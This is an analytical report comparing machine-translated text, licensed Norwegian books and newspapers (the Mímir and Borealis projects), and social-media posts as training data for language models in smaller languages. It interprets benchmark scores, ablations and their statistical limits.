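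Machine conversion can also supply training text in a script that the data lacks. Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters, which a model trained only on Indian scripts handles poorly. A model trained on native and translated Malayalam in Malayalam script scored 47.0 on a version of MILU in Latin letters. A model trained with text that Gemma 4 had converted into Latin letters scored 64.4. The two models' training also differed in other ways, and people spell less consistently than a program does, so the gain on real messages may be smaller.

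### Why translated tests favour translated training text

Many widely used benchmarks in languages other than English are translated from English, so they resemble translated training text. Both cover topics that English speakers write about, such as American school science, and both contain translators' literal phrasing. They can also share mistakes. If translators regularly render a technical term wrongly, a model trained on their output learns the wrong term and can interpret a test question that uses it, while a model trained on native text may misinterpret the question.

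According to *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Park and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on translated data adapt to its quirks and score too high on tests with the same quirks. The paper also cites a 2025 study that traced many wrong answers on a Spanish translation of MMLU to translation problems such as mistranslated terms and ambiguous options.

Idahl and colleagues compared how closely native and translated training documents matched the subject matter of test questions. They represented questions and documents as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, then found the 20 documents nearest to each question. If native and translated documents had been equally close, translations would have made up half of these. They made up 82% for ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, and 53% for HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues. Leaked test questions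 are unlikely to explain the models' higher scores, because removing English documents that overlapped with the tests made no difference to a small model.

The format of the training text matters too. About two fifths of the English text that Nvidia and AI4Bharat set out to translate consisted of questions and answers that a model had written from web pages. Such material can improve test scores. Wang and colleagues' model scored 26.5% on Global MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 32.3% after a short period of further training on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions, code and instructions. The model may have learned some new facts, but it probably also learned how to answer questions of this type.

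Wang and colleagues also give the best example of how much the choice of test can change the conclusion. They translated their English pages into nine languages, including Swahili and Welsh, to make TransWebEdu, a collection of 1.7 trillion tokens. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on it, then continued pretraining on a mixture in which about half the text, some 45 billion tokens across ten languages, was ordinary web text. The table compares both versions with Llama 3.2, a general model of the same size, and with the best model built for the language or region.

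| Test | TransWebEdu only | With web text added | Llama 3.2 | Regional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian, translated reasoning tests | 47.5 | 49.8 | 44.7 | 49.4 |
| Indonesian, written by native speakers | 48.8 | 57.6 | 52.5 | 62.6 |
| French grammar and vocabulary | 65.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| Swahili, translated reasoning tests | 44.4 | 44.4 | 38.3 | 40.6 |
| Welsh, translated reasoning tests | 38.7 | 40.1 | 31.8 | 37.1 |

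The model trained only on TransWebEdu beat Llama 3.2 on the translated Indonesian tests. On the test that native speakers wrote about everyday life in Indonesia, it scored below Llama and no better than guessing between the two options. Adding web text raised the score on this test by nearly 9 points, but scores on the translated tests by only about 2. French grammar and vocabulary scores rose by almost 10 points. Each language got only about 4.5 billion tokens of web text, compared with well over 100 billion tokens of translations, so a small share of native text made up much of the shortfall.

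A developer who had seen only the translated tests would have concluded that native Indonesian text was hardly worth collecting.

### The languages with the least text

Translated text could help languages like Maltese and Welsh most, but researchers have tested it least on them. *MultiSynt/MT* increases the amount of open text 182-fold in Maltese and 153-fold in Irish, but its main experiments cover five languages that already have plenty of text. Idahl and colleagues say that the benefit for the smallest languages is still unverified. Nvidia and AI4Bharat released translations in 22 Indian languages but trained models on only the 12 largest. For the other ten, including Bodo, Santali and Manipuri, they have not yet established whether their automatic quality scores agree with native speakers' judgments.

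The Welsh and Swahili scores from TransWebEdu are the main evidence that the method works with little native text. The TransWebEdu model beat every other model that Wang and colleagues tested in both languages, including a Welsh-capable model with more than twice as many parameters. But its margin over guessing was small. Pythia, a model trained mainly on English, scored 31.6 in Welsh and 36.9 in Swahili on the same tests, compared with 38.7 and 44.4 for the TransWebEdu model. All the tests come from English originals, and Wang and colleagues had no matching model trained only on native Welsh or Swahili. Their results show that a model trained on translations handles English-style questions in these languages better than its rivals do, but they did not test whether it knows anything about Wales.

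The method also depends on a machine translator, which must itself be trained on native sentences paired with translations, and often on ordinary native text as well. The system Wang and colleagues used covers 200 languages, a small fraction of the world's total. GPT-4.1 translates poorly into Kanuri, which suggests that a corpus made with a weak translator could contain many errors.

A translator that supports a language may still not produce usable text in it. For Manipuri, Nvidia and AI4Bharat found that their translator was unreliable when it wrote long documents in the language's own script, Meitei Mayek. They had it write in Bengali script instead and converted the letters with a fixed table. Some different Bengali letters become the same letter in Meitei Mayek, so the conversion can make different words look the same. The collection contains about 50 billion tokens of Manipuri text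 converted this way, and native readers still need to check the conversion.

In Kunz's experiment, models trained on translated text tended to have lower perplexity when the translator performed better on the source language. With 100 megabytes of text, the model trained on translations from Swedish had a perplexity of 38 on English web pages, compared with 64 for Kinyarwanda and 79 for Upper Sorbian, a small Slavic language of eastern Germany. However, translation quality did not predict grammar scores, which may help explain why poor Tamil translations were still useful.

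The smallest languages need some native text even if developers plan to rely on translation. The amount can be far smaller than pretraining requires, because a translation model trained on a modest set of paired sentences can produce billions of tokens. A carefully translated set of sentences is therefore unusually valuable for a small language. However, a single error in the translation model can end up in thousands of documents, and the translated text still contains only what English speakers wrote.

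The native text that developers compare with translated text may already include machine translations. Kunz cites research showing that a large share of web text in low-resource languages is machine-translated, often without a label. A model trained on "native" Swahili from the web may therefore have learned partly from bad translations, in which case experiments understate the value of text that Swahili speakers wrote. Idahl and colleagues expect their corpus to end up in future web crawls and in the training data of future machine translators. As that happens, developers who want text that people wrote in the language will have more reason to get it from a source that can vouch for its origin.

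## Licensed books and newspapers as a substitute

Publishers and libraries usually know who wrote the text they hold. A Norwegian experiment called Mímir directly tested what such text adds to a language model.

In November 2023, Norwegian rights holders asked the government to pay for the use of their works in training AI. On 8 December, the Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library to investigate, according to NTNU's *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content*. The library worked with the University of Oslo and NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim, and the three had about six months. The government wanted evidence to help it design a compensation scheme for authors.

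### How the experiment worked

The National Library of Norway's report *The Mímir Project* (2024) describes two collections of text. The "base" collection has 40 billion words, including Wikipedia and web crawls, and leaves out copyrighted books and newspapers. The "extended" collection includes them and has 82 billion words. The experiment measures what publishers' text adds for a model that already learns from the Norwegian web. It does not measure the value of copyrighted text as a whole, because most web pages are under copyright too.

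The team trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters:

- Four core models each trained on about 160 billion words, counting repeats. Two started from scratch, one on each collection. The other two continued the pretraining of Mistral 7B, a mostly English model from the French company Mistral.
- Nine models took the base model trained from scratch and trained it on another 25 billion words or so of protected text, such as only newspapers or only fiction.
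- Four were versions of the core models fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions with answers.

The researchers then tested the models on 28 tasks in nine areas, from grammar and translation to sentiment and world knowledge. The table shows the average gain over the base model trained from scratch.

| Protected text | Words in the collection | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, from the start (extended) | 82 billion, with the base text | +6.73% |
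| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 billion | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone brought nearly the whole gain, but the nonfiction books still appear to help. Every model in the last five rows trained on the same number of words, and the model that got both kinds of text saw less than half as many newspaper words as the one that got only newspapers. If each kind had contributed in proportion to its share, the combined gain would have been about 4.6%. The actual gain was higher, which suggests that a model learns partly different things from newspapers and nonfiction.

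Fiction lowered the overall score, but the model trained on it produced the most varied text. That model was also the worst at grammar and punctuation. The researchers call this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian novelist known for long sentences with few full stops.

### The result for models that start from Mistral

Protected text made much less difference to the two models that started from Mistral. The National Library ranked the four core models in each area, with 1 as the best and ties allowed.

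| Area | From scratch, base | From scratch, extended | From Mistral, base | From Mistral, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| World knowledge | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Everyday reasoning | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Norwegian language | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Summarising | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Translation | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
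| Variation and readability | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Among the models trained from scratch, the one with protected text ranked higher in all nine areas. Among those that started from Mistral, the one with protected text ranked higher in four areas, lower in three and equal in two. The National Library calls the difference between the two Mistral-based models very small and says it still needs a significance test. In its discussion, the library also puts these two models in the opposite order on Norwegian language and on fairness and truthfulness, so their rankings in those areas are uncertain.

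Starting from Mistral helped more than adding protected text did. The Mistral model trained without protected text outranked the from-scratch model trained with it in six of the nine areas. The exceptions were Norwegian language, summarising, and variation and readability, all of which depend on writing Norwegian well. In variation and readability, the Mistral model trained with protected text ranked first and the one trained without it ranked last. If the rankings hold up, edited Norwegian text may improve a model's writing even when it adds little to its other abilities.

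Cross-lingual transfer could explain the smaller effect. Well-edited text may teach a new model to follow an argument or summarise a passage, but Mistral had already learned to do that, mostly from English. If so, a developer building on Mistral can do without much of the publishers' text. Another plausible explanation is that Mistral had already trained on protected text, perhaps including some in Norwegian. In that case, the developer has already used such text without knowing whose it was. The National Library points out that nobody outside the company can check this, because Mistral's training data is unknown.

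Neither explanation means that a model needs no Norwegian text. Both Mistral models trained on a large amount of it from the base collection, and the experiment didn't include a model trained without any.

Instruction fine-tuning consistently raised the scores of all four core models, but it did not replace good pretraining text. The researchers conclude that the main advantage comes from pretraining. If the gains were about equal in points, the gaps between the models stayed about the same in points and shrank slightly as percentages.

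### How far the figures can be trusted

The extended collection has twice as much text as the base collection, but that probably explains little of its advantage. In 160 billion words of training, a model goes through the base collection about four times and the extended one about twice. By the formula for effective data, with λ = 1/16, this would equal about 150 billion fresh words for the base model and 158 billion for the extended one, a difference of only 5%. The kind of text probably mattered more, but protected books and newspapers account for only 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words.

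The results for single kinds of text are harder to interpret because those models trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model, so part of their gain may come from the additional training. A fairer comparison would have given the base model another 10,000 steps on its own text. The extended model also had no extra steps, so its lead over the newspaper model might have been larger with equal training.

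The models also made more passes through the smaller collections, with more than five through fiction and translated books but only about two through newspapers. The National Library acknowledges that this method amplifies the effect of each kind of text. It says an alternative would be to remove one kind at a time from the extended collection and train each model from scratch, but estimates that comparing the two approaches would take about five times the computing power.

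The overall scores combine measures on different scales, such as the percentage of correct answers and BLEU. For each task, the team also used the prompt and number of worked examples that gave each model its best score. This can favour a model with erratic results over one that does equally well with every prompt.

A newer version of the Norwegian benchmark *NorEval* deals with some of these problems. The Language Technology Group's *NorEval dashboard* converts each score before averaging:

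normalised score = 100 × (score − chance) / (maximum − chance).

On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25% on average. An increase from 30% to 35% raises the raw score by a sixth, but it doubles the score, from 6.7 to 13.3, on a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. A percentage gain in raw scores is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned unless the chance level is known.

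The dashboard also gives error bars. For a test with n questions and a share v of correct answers, the standard error is √(v(1 − v)/n), and the dashboard adds a term for how much scores vary between prompts. Applying the formula without the prompt term to Mímir gives a rough idea of which differences could be chance. Suppose each of the 28 tasks had 500 questions and the base model got half of them right. The standard error of the difference between two models' average scores would then be about 0.6 points. A gain of 6.37% would be 3.2 points, far too large to come from the choice of questions. But the gap between newspapers and all protected text would be only 0.2 points, and the loss from fiction 0.7 points, so either could easily be chance. This calculation does not cover differences between training runs, and the team trained each model only once.

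The tests also don't reward much of what fiction might teach. The researchers write that they lack proper ways to assess creative writing in Norwegian, and that their tests may favour commercially useful tasks that are easy to automate. A model that writes better dialogue or sustains a longer story would hardly score higher. *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), co-written by the director of Kopinor, which licenses copying for Norwegian authors and publishers, argues that books contribute long connected texts, complex reasoning, specialist knowledge and a wider range of genres. That may be true, but the overall Mímir scores do not measure these contributions separately.

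Mímir's world-knowledge category combines science, geography, history and culture, which is a more serious limitation for judging the need for local data. Etxaniz and colleagues separated local from global questions in Basque and found that training on more Basque text raised the local score in English but lowered the global one. Such changes would cancel out in Mímir's average. The Mistral model trained with protected text could therefore have known more about Norway and less about the rest of the world without ranking higher.

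### When some newspapers dropped out

The National Library had older agreements with some newspapers that let it use their text for language technology. The wording varied, but the agreements tended to treat the text as a source of words and sentence structures more than of ideas. After the experiment, some rights holders reinterpreted their agreements. Models trained without about 1 billion words of newspapers performed about as well as the earlier models.

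This result is unsurprising, because a billion words is 2.5% of the base collection and about 1% of the extended one, and many of the remaining pages cover the same events in similar language. It suggests that a developer can lose a few newspapers without a measurable drop in average scores. It does not show that losing all 9 billion words of newspapers would be harmless, and an average could hide the loss of facts that only one local paper reported.

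Another Norwegian group, the research centre at NTNU that took part in Mímir, has since moved to the reduced collection. According to its technical report, *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026), the group replaced its National Library text in early 2025 with an updated "Mímir core" of openly licensed library text and web crawls. The share of copyrighted material in its Norwegian corpus fell substantially over successive versions, while the amount of text from industry partners grew. Those partners include the newspaper VG, its owner Schibsted and the broadcaster NRK, so the group still relies on professional journalism.

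### From Mímir to Borealis

Official summaries of Mímir usually mention only its main result. The Norwegian Directorate of Health, in *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material*, reports that models trained with protected Norwegian material "achieve better quality". The preamble to Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026) describes the "substantial value" of such material as established by Mímir. Both statements fit the results for models trained from scratch, but not those for models that started from Mistral, where the effect was small and mixed.

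The National Library builds its current Norwegian models, called Borealis, on Google's open Gemma models rather than training them from scratch. Its IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, said at a launch in August 2026 that it had to do this to have any chance, as Nygård-Hansen (2026) reports in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*. The Mistral comparison is therefore a better guide to what newspapers, for which the state now pays publishers, might add to Borealis.

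Gemma is also newer than Mistral 7B and comes in larger versions, so newspapers could affect it differently. Google's models may already be better at Norwegian, which would leave less for newspapers to add. But they may also learn more facts from the same newspapers, since larger models can learn a fact from fewer mentions.

The first Borealis models, from May 2026, allow a clean but very limited comparison. The National Library of Norway (2026) released five sizes, each in a full and an open version. According to NbAiLab's *borealis-1b*, a model card from the library's AI laboratory, the only difference in fine-tuning data was that the full version was also trained to write headlines and opening paragraphs, using 10,000 tasks made from protected newspapers. The library saw slight improvements on some measures and expects larger ones from pretraining on the newspapers.

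Such a small set could hardly teach a model much about Norway, but it could make the model better at summarising, since a headline and an opening paragraph condense an article. So licensed newspapers can be useful as examples of a task as well as a source of facts and language, although the slight improvements could also be due to chance.

Borealis 2 followed in August 2026 and used newspapers in pretraining as well. NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview* lists 47.6 billion words of training text for one version, which starts from a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. Licensed newspapers make up 6.4 billion of these words, or 13%, including repeated text. Without repetition, they came to 3.5 billion words.

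Nearly all the repetition was in Nynorsk, the less widely used of Norway's two written standards. The laboratory had 318 million words of Nynorsk newspapers and used them ten times. They make up 29% of the Nynorsk training text, compared with 13% for newspapers in Bokmål. By the formula with λ = 1/16, ten passes over these newspapers would help about as much as 2.5 billion fresh words of the same kind. Any noticeable difference that licensed newspapers make to Borealis 2 is therefore most likely to appear in Nynorsk, where other text is scarce. The model card includes no scores and no comparison with a version trained without newspapers.

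*Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026), published by Sigma2, which supplies the computing power, argues that a model refined on a well-defined domain can outperform a far larger one in that domain. It presents no measurements for Borealis.

An independent test on Norwegian law found no such advantage over the starting model. In *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked Borealis 2 and the Gemma 4 model it came from for the amounts, limits and other figures in force under Norwegian rules on given dates. Before running the test, Nicolaysen predicted that Borealis 2 would give outdated figures more often than the Gemma 4 model. The prediction was based on a warning in an audit of the first Borealis models that knowledge of Norwegian rules becomes a weakness when the rules change.

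Borealis 2 gave outdated answers about as often as Gemma 4. Among the 411 questions to which both models gave a usable answer, Borealis 2 alone was outdated on 10 and Gemma 4 alone on 11. Both models knew strikingly little. Of all 503 questions, Borealis 2 answered 14 correctly and Gemma 4 answered 23, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Borealis 2 scored this low even though its training text included 3.7 million Bokmål words from Lovdata, the legal database from which the questions came.

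Nicolaysen stresses that the comparison does not isolate the effect of newspapers, because the two models also differ in the rest of their later training. Exact figures in regulations are also an extreme case, because a newspaper may mention a given limit once or twice, and a model usually needs many more mentions to recall it. For questions about such figures, a developer would do better to let the model search the law than to license more articles.

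Under the Norwegian agreement, newspaper text must also be at least one year old when a model is released, according to the National Library of Norway's licence page (2026). For Borealis 2, the cutoff was January 2025, more than a year and a half before release. Licensed newspapers can teach such a model about Norwegian politics and place names, but not about what people are currently discussing.

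The National Library could run an ablation on Gemma, replacing the 6.4 billion words of newspapers with the same amount of other Norwegian text. Tests in Nynorsk and on facts about Norway would be especially informative.

### Models trained only on open or licensed text

Some developers avoid all text used without permission. Mímir's base collection was less strict, since it included ordinary web crawls. A rule against unlicensed text may exclude local web pages as well as books and newspapers, so it matters how well the resulting models work in local languages.

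The Swiss model Apertus can be roughly compared with the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that is the same size, since both trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Apertus's developers used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had opted out. On the *INCLUDE-2.0* exam questions in their original languages, Apertus scored 16 points lower than Llama.

It is unclear whether the stricter choice of text hurt local knowledge in particular. Apertus scored 15 points lower than Llama on questions whose answers are the same everywhere and 13 points lower on those about facts found mainly in local sources, so in raw points the gap was no wider on local knowledge. But guessing earns 25%, and Apertus's margin above that was about half of Llama's on the universal questions and only about a third on the local ones. Apertus's training was also spread over many more languages, so the comparison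 does not isolate the effect of respecting opt-outs.

In the Netherlands, the research organisation TNO is building a Dutch model with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which provides computing for universities, according to TNO's *GPT‑NL*. According to Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), the project was started to find out how generative AI can be developed within privacy and copyright law. A working model would show that this is possible, but only an ablation would show how much the legal limits reduce the model's performance in Dutch.

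## Social-media posts and what they add

Newspapers and books contain little of the casual language that people use with each other online. Meta said its models would learn this language, including dialect, slang and humour, from Europeans' posts.

### What posts contain that edited text lacks

*ARBERT & MARBERT* (Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and Nagoudi, 2021) lists features of social-media language that ordinary training text captures badly, including abbreviations, emoticons, hashtags, new words and letters repeated for effect. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collects thousands of Chinese examples. For example, people type "886" for "bye-bye" because the digits sound like the phrase, and "yyds", from the first letters of four syllables, for "forever legendary".

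Slang can also give familiar words new meanings. The Chinese term for "fish farming", for example, now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. A model must use the surrounding text to tell which meaning applies, as *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) points out in a study of Reddit. Slang also changes quickly and often marks group membership, according to *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), a study of queer slang.

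*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) collected 2.2 billion tweets from users who gave a location in Nigeria. About 77% are in English and 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, and another 1% mix the two. One reads "She don already made up her mind sha", and another includes "stop spewing rubbish, mumu", where "mumu" means fool. In a random sample of 30,000 tweets, 1.6% were offensive and 0.16% hateful. At that rate, 200 million tweets would contain more than 3 million offensive ones. The Indonesian models trained on translated text were probably missing local insults like these.

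One of the models Tonneau and colleagues tested had learned to recognise hate speech from American posts. It gave very high hate scores to tweets containing the Hausa for "How are you", because one of the words looks like an American antisemitic slur. The model made this mistake because it had learned what counts as hateful from the wrong country's posts, not because it lacked informal text. It had already trained on tweets in many languages.

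### Tweets compared with formal text

Abdul-Mageed and colleagues trained two Arabic models with the same basic design and about 160 million parameters each. Both models label text or find passages in it, rather than writing answers as chat models do. ARBERT learned from 6.5 billion tokens of books, news, Wikipedia and other web pages, nearly all in Modern Standard Arabic. MARBERT learned from a billion tweets, or 15.6 billion tokens, in both standard Arabic and dialects. They then fine-tuned both models on examples of each task.

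They scored most tasks with F1, which combines two figures:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

For hate speech, the precision P is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and the recall R is the share of hateful posts that the model flags. Suppose 100 posts are hateful and a model flags 80 posts, 60 of them correctly. P is then 75%, R is 60% and F1 is 66.7 out of 100. When a test has several categories, such as positive, negative and neutral, researchers often average the F1 scores of the categories. This average, called macro-F1, gives rare and common categories equal weight.

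The table shows F1 scores for the two Arabic models.

| Task | ARBERT (formal text) | MARBERT (tweets) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.5 | 94.0 |
| Irony, emotion, hate speech and similar | 74.2 | 77.1 |
| Region of a dialect | 88.5 | 90.7 |
| Topic of an article | 92.7 | 91.0 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 76.8 | 71.9 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 57.8 | 48.8 |

ARBERT and MARBERT had almost equal overall scores, at 76.1 and 76.0. Each model tended to do better on the kind of text it was trained on, even within a single task. At finding names, MARBERT scored higher on tweets (66.7 to 59.2) and ARBERT scored higher on broadcast news (96.2 to 79.1).

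MARBERT had more than twice as much text and training as ARBERT, which may explain part of its lead on sentiment but not why it did worse on news. Another possible cause of its low question-answering score is that it had trained only on short passages and never on Wikipedia, the source of some of the questions. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues continued MARBERT's pretraining on formal text, in longer passages. Its question-answering score rose to 62.1 and its overall score to 77.4, higher than either original model, while its sentiment score stayed at 94.0. Formal text therefore added abilities that tweets had not supplied.

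### Nigerian tweets compared with other tweets

A company that wants posts from a particular region needs to know whether they improve a model more than posts from elsewhere. Tonneau and colleagues tested this for hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. They fine-tuned several models, including versions of the multilingual model XLM-R with different further pretraining, on the same 4,012 labelled Nigerian tweets and compared the results.

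Each model then ranked the 30,000 random tweets by how likely they were to be hateful. The measure, average precision, is 100 if every hateful tweet comes before every harmless one. A random order would score about 0.16, because about 0.16% of tweets are hateful.

| Model | Pretraining text | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | General web text in many languages | 22.1 |
| XLM-T | The same, then 198 million tweets in many languages | 22.5 |
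| NaijaXLM-T, small | The same as XLM-R, then 198 million Nigerian tweets | 33.1 |
| NaijaXLM-T, full | The same as XLM-R, then 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets | 33.7 |
| XLM-R Naija | The same as XLM-R, then news in Nigerian Pidgin | 19.1 |
| BERTweet | English tweets only | 34.0 |

XLM-T and the small NaijaXLM-T have the same design and were trained on the same number of tweets, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of Nigerian tweets. Those tweets raised the score by more than 10 points, but using eleven times as many added almost nothing. This fits noyb's argument that posts from a tenth of users would be enough. However, Tonneau and colleagues sampled tweets at random rather than from people who had consented, and they tested only one task.

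NaijaXLM-T did better than BERTweet only when both had less varied labelled examples to learn from. Otherwise, BERTweet did just as well without any special selection of Nigerian tweets. Most Nigerian tweets are in English, and Tonneau and colleagues suggest that BERTweet's training text probably included some of them. For a country where people post mostly in English, a large collection of English posts may therefore replace much of the local collection.

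These scores are uncertain by about 4 points either way, because the random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets. They also don't show whether Nigerian newspapers could have replaced the posts. The one model trained on additional news did badly, but that news was in Pidgin, which accounts for a small share of the tweets.

Labelled local examples made an even larger difference than local pretraining. XLM-T scored 0.6 when fine-tuned to detect hate speech on American posts and 22.5 when fine-tuned on the 4,012 Nigerian tweets. Pretraining on abusive posts was no substitute for pretraining on general text or a broader range of posts. HateBERT, which was adapted to abusive posts, scored only 7.6 after fine-tuning on the same Nigerian tweets.

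### A mixture of posts and news in African languages

Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025), in *AfroXLMR-Social*, continued pretraining AfroXLMR, a model for African languages, on 3.56 million sentences in 14 languages, about half from posts on X and half from news sites. They then fine-tuned the original and the adapted model on three tasks. The table shows the average macro-F1 over 14 languages for each task.

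| Task | AfroXLMR | AfroXLMR-Social |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 51.4 | 58.2 |
| Emotion | 44.3 | 51.5 |
| Hate speech | 65.2 | 69.8 |

Belay and colleagues describe the improvement as 1 to 30 points across 19 languages, but their detailed results range from a loss of 0.8 points for hate speech in Hausa to a gain of 33 points for sentiment in Swahili. They also give two scores for the adapted model's sentiment analysis in Hausa, 81.7 and 62.7. Using the lower score, the average for sentiment would be 56.9.

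The largest gains partly reflect poor starting scores. The original model scored only 28.3 on Swahili sentiment, a three-category test on which a model that always gives the same answer can score up to 33.3. Its fine-tuning had probably largely failed. Further pretraining on the unlabelled texts of the emotion test raised the Swahili score to 59.3, almost as high as the 61.4 from the full corpus of posts and news, which is much larger.

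Belay and colleagues did not train a version on posts alone or news alone, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from posts. The score for hate speech rose by 8 points in Xhosa, for which the corpus had only news, and by 1.5 points in Twi, for which it had only posts. These results don't isolate the effect of either kind of text, because a single model learned from all the languages together and could transfer what it learned between them. Some of the news sites also publish readers' comments, so the news text may not be entirely formal.

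Five of the 19 languages were not in the corpus, yet the sentiment score for Algerian Arabic rose by 12 points and the emotion score for Mozambican Portuguese by 15. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from related languages or from the additional training. The experiment is good evidence that a small corpus close to the task can help, but it only weakly supports the claim that the corpus has to consist of social-media posts.

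### Slang and dialect in large chat models

Chat models can do some of these tasks without any fine-tuning. On the African sentiment test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both averaged 62.6, higher than AfroXLMR-Social. On hate speech, AfroXLMR-Social averaged 68.8 over 15 languages and GPT-4o 63.5, but AfroXLMR-Social's lead depended on labelled examples. It scored 91.2 to GPT-4o's 78.0 in Swahili, where it had 14,760 examples, but 46.0 to GPT-4o's 69.7 in Algerian Arabic, where it had 716. Newer chat models may do better. OpenAI and Google do not disclose how many posts their models learned from, so these scores do not show that a model can do these tasks without training on social-media posts.

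New slang is a harder test. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on words that had recently entered Korean. One word, for a sudden awkward silence, combines one syllable from each of three other words. Kim and colleagues dated each word and compared the date with each model's cutoff, when its training text ends. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5.6 Sol and the average for the 13 commercial models.

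| Task | Average, words before cutoff | Average, words after cutoff | GPT-5.6 Sol, before | GPT-5.6 Sol, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word alone | 34.7 | 11.1 | 57.5 | 19.5 |
| Define it after seeing one sentence that uses it | 51.7 | 31.2 | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Pick the word that fits a gap, from four options | 91.1 | 83.3 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

Models can often guess roughly what an unfamiliar word means from the sentence around it. This matters because users rarely send a slang word by itself. Colloquial words were the hardest to define without context, at 27% compared with 37% for words from official and institutional life. One sentence of context closed most of that gap, adding about 20 points for colloquial words and 13 for institutional ones.

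In a closer comparison of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the new words from its own cutoff year. At first, a new word appears too rarely for most models to learn it. Posts may contain the word earliest, but a single collection of posts cannot teach a model next year's slang, so the developer would have to keep collecting posts and retraining the model. Web search is another way to keep up, but Kim and colleagues found that it only narrowed the gap.

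Models from Korean companies had no advantage. HyperCLOVA X 007, from the search company Naver, defined 33.8% of the older words and 9.6% of the newer ones, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash defined 64.9% and 25.8%. The models differ in many ways besides their Korean text, but the result shows that a general model can learn more local slang than a regional one.

Zhao and colleagues asked 18 models to define 4,759 Chinese slang expressions without letting them reason first. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got 67.7% right and GPT-5.1 got 50.9%. They scored similarly on abbreviations of English phrases, but on abbreviations of Chinese phrases Kimi scored 76.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 47.4%. More informal Chinese text in Kimi's training could explain this gap, but Zhao and colleagues had no way to test that. Kimi's overall lead shrank to 6 points on a second set of tasks, most of which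 offered a choice of answers or an example of the expression in use.

Understanding slang is also easier than using it naturally. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) found that GPT-4o did well on many tests of English slang, but that its knowledge of how slang works differed from human usage. The study compared the model's slang with dictionary entries, which may lag behind how people talk.

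Most of the evidence on dialect comes from smaller models. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 open models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on about 3,000 exam questions that people had translated into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. Performance varied substantially between dialects. The questions cover academic and professional subjects, so the test measures whether a model understands a question in dialect but gives little evidence of whether it can chat in one.

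### What posts teach about customs

In *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to extract knowledge of customs from social-media posts. They collected 720,000 English comments from TikTok under the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". Language models extracted the customs mentioned, and software grouped comments about the same custom. Shi and colleagues dropped groups with fewer than five comments, had a model summarise the rest, and removed offensive material and personal information. This left about 12,000 descriptions. A similar process produced another 11,000 from Reddit.

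Each description has an agreement level, the share of comments in the group that support it. For example, the level is 0.8 for Norwegians eating candy only on Saturdays and 0.5 for tipping not being expected in Australia. Reference works tend to state customs as plain facts, so these levels add useful information about disagreement. But the levels reflect the opinions of people who comment in English under these hashtags, who may not be Norwegian or Australian.

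Fine-tuning on the descriptions helped only a little. Shi and colleagues asked models practical questions, such as how to thank a waiter in Japan, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers reflected the relevant custom. The open model Mixtral scored 66.9 before fine-tuning, and its best fine-tuned version scored 68.7. That version got worse on a separate test of how Americans and Indians interpret sentences, by 3.6 points for Americans and 5.4 for Indians. Another version improved on both tests, but by at most 1.6 points.

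Many of these customs are probably described outside posts too. Annotators checked 200 of the TikTok descriptions and could trace 93% of them to information online, though some of that information may have been in other posts. The original Mixtral also did better on customs mentioned in many comments than on those mentioned in few, which suggests it had already learned the common ones elsewhere.

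The hashtags favour customs that surprise visitors, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to post about what shocks them, so *CultureBank* underrepresents ordinary customs. Guo and colleagues found these ordinary customs the hardest to look up on the web. Locals might mention more of them in passing when they talk to each other, but *CultureBank* contains only English comments, many of them about countries other than the commenter's own.

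### Noise, privacy and unrepresentative users

Developers have to discard a lot of what they collect. Even after the filtering in *CultureBank*, annotators judged about 15% of a sample of TikTok descriptions too generic to be meaningful. Kim and colleagues searched posts, news and conversations for new Korean words, and only 19% of their 2,000 most promising candidates were real. Developers also have to remove spam, and researchers still train filters for it, including one based on MARBERT in *Spam and Sentiment Detection in Arabic Tweets Using MARBERT Model* (2026).

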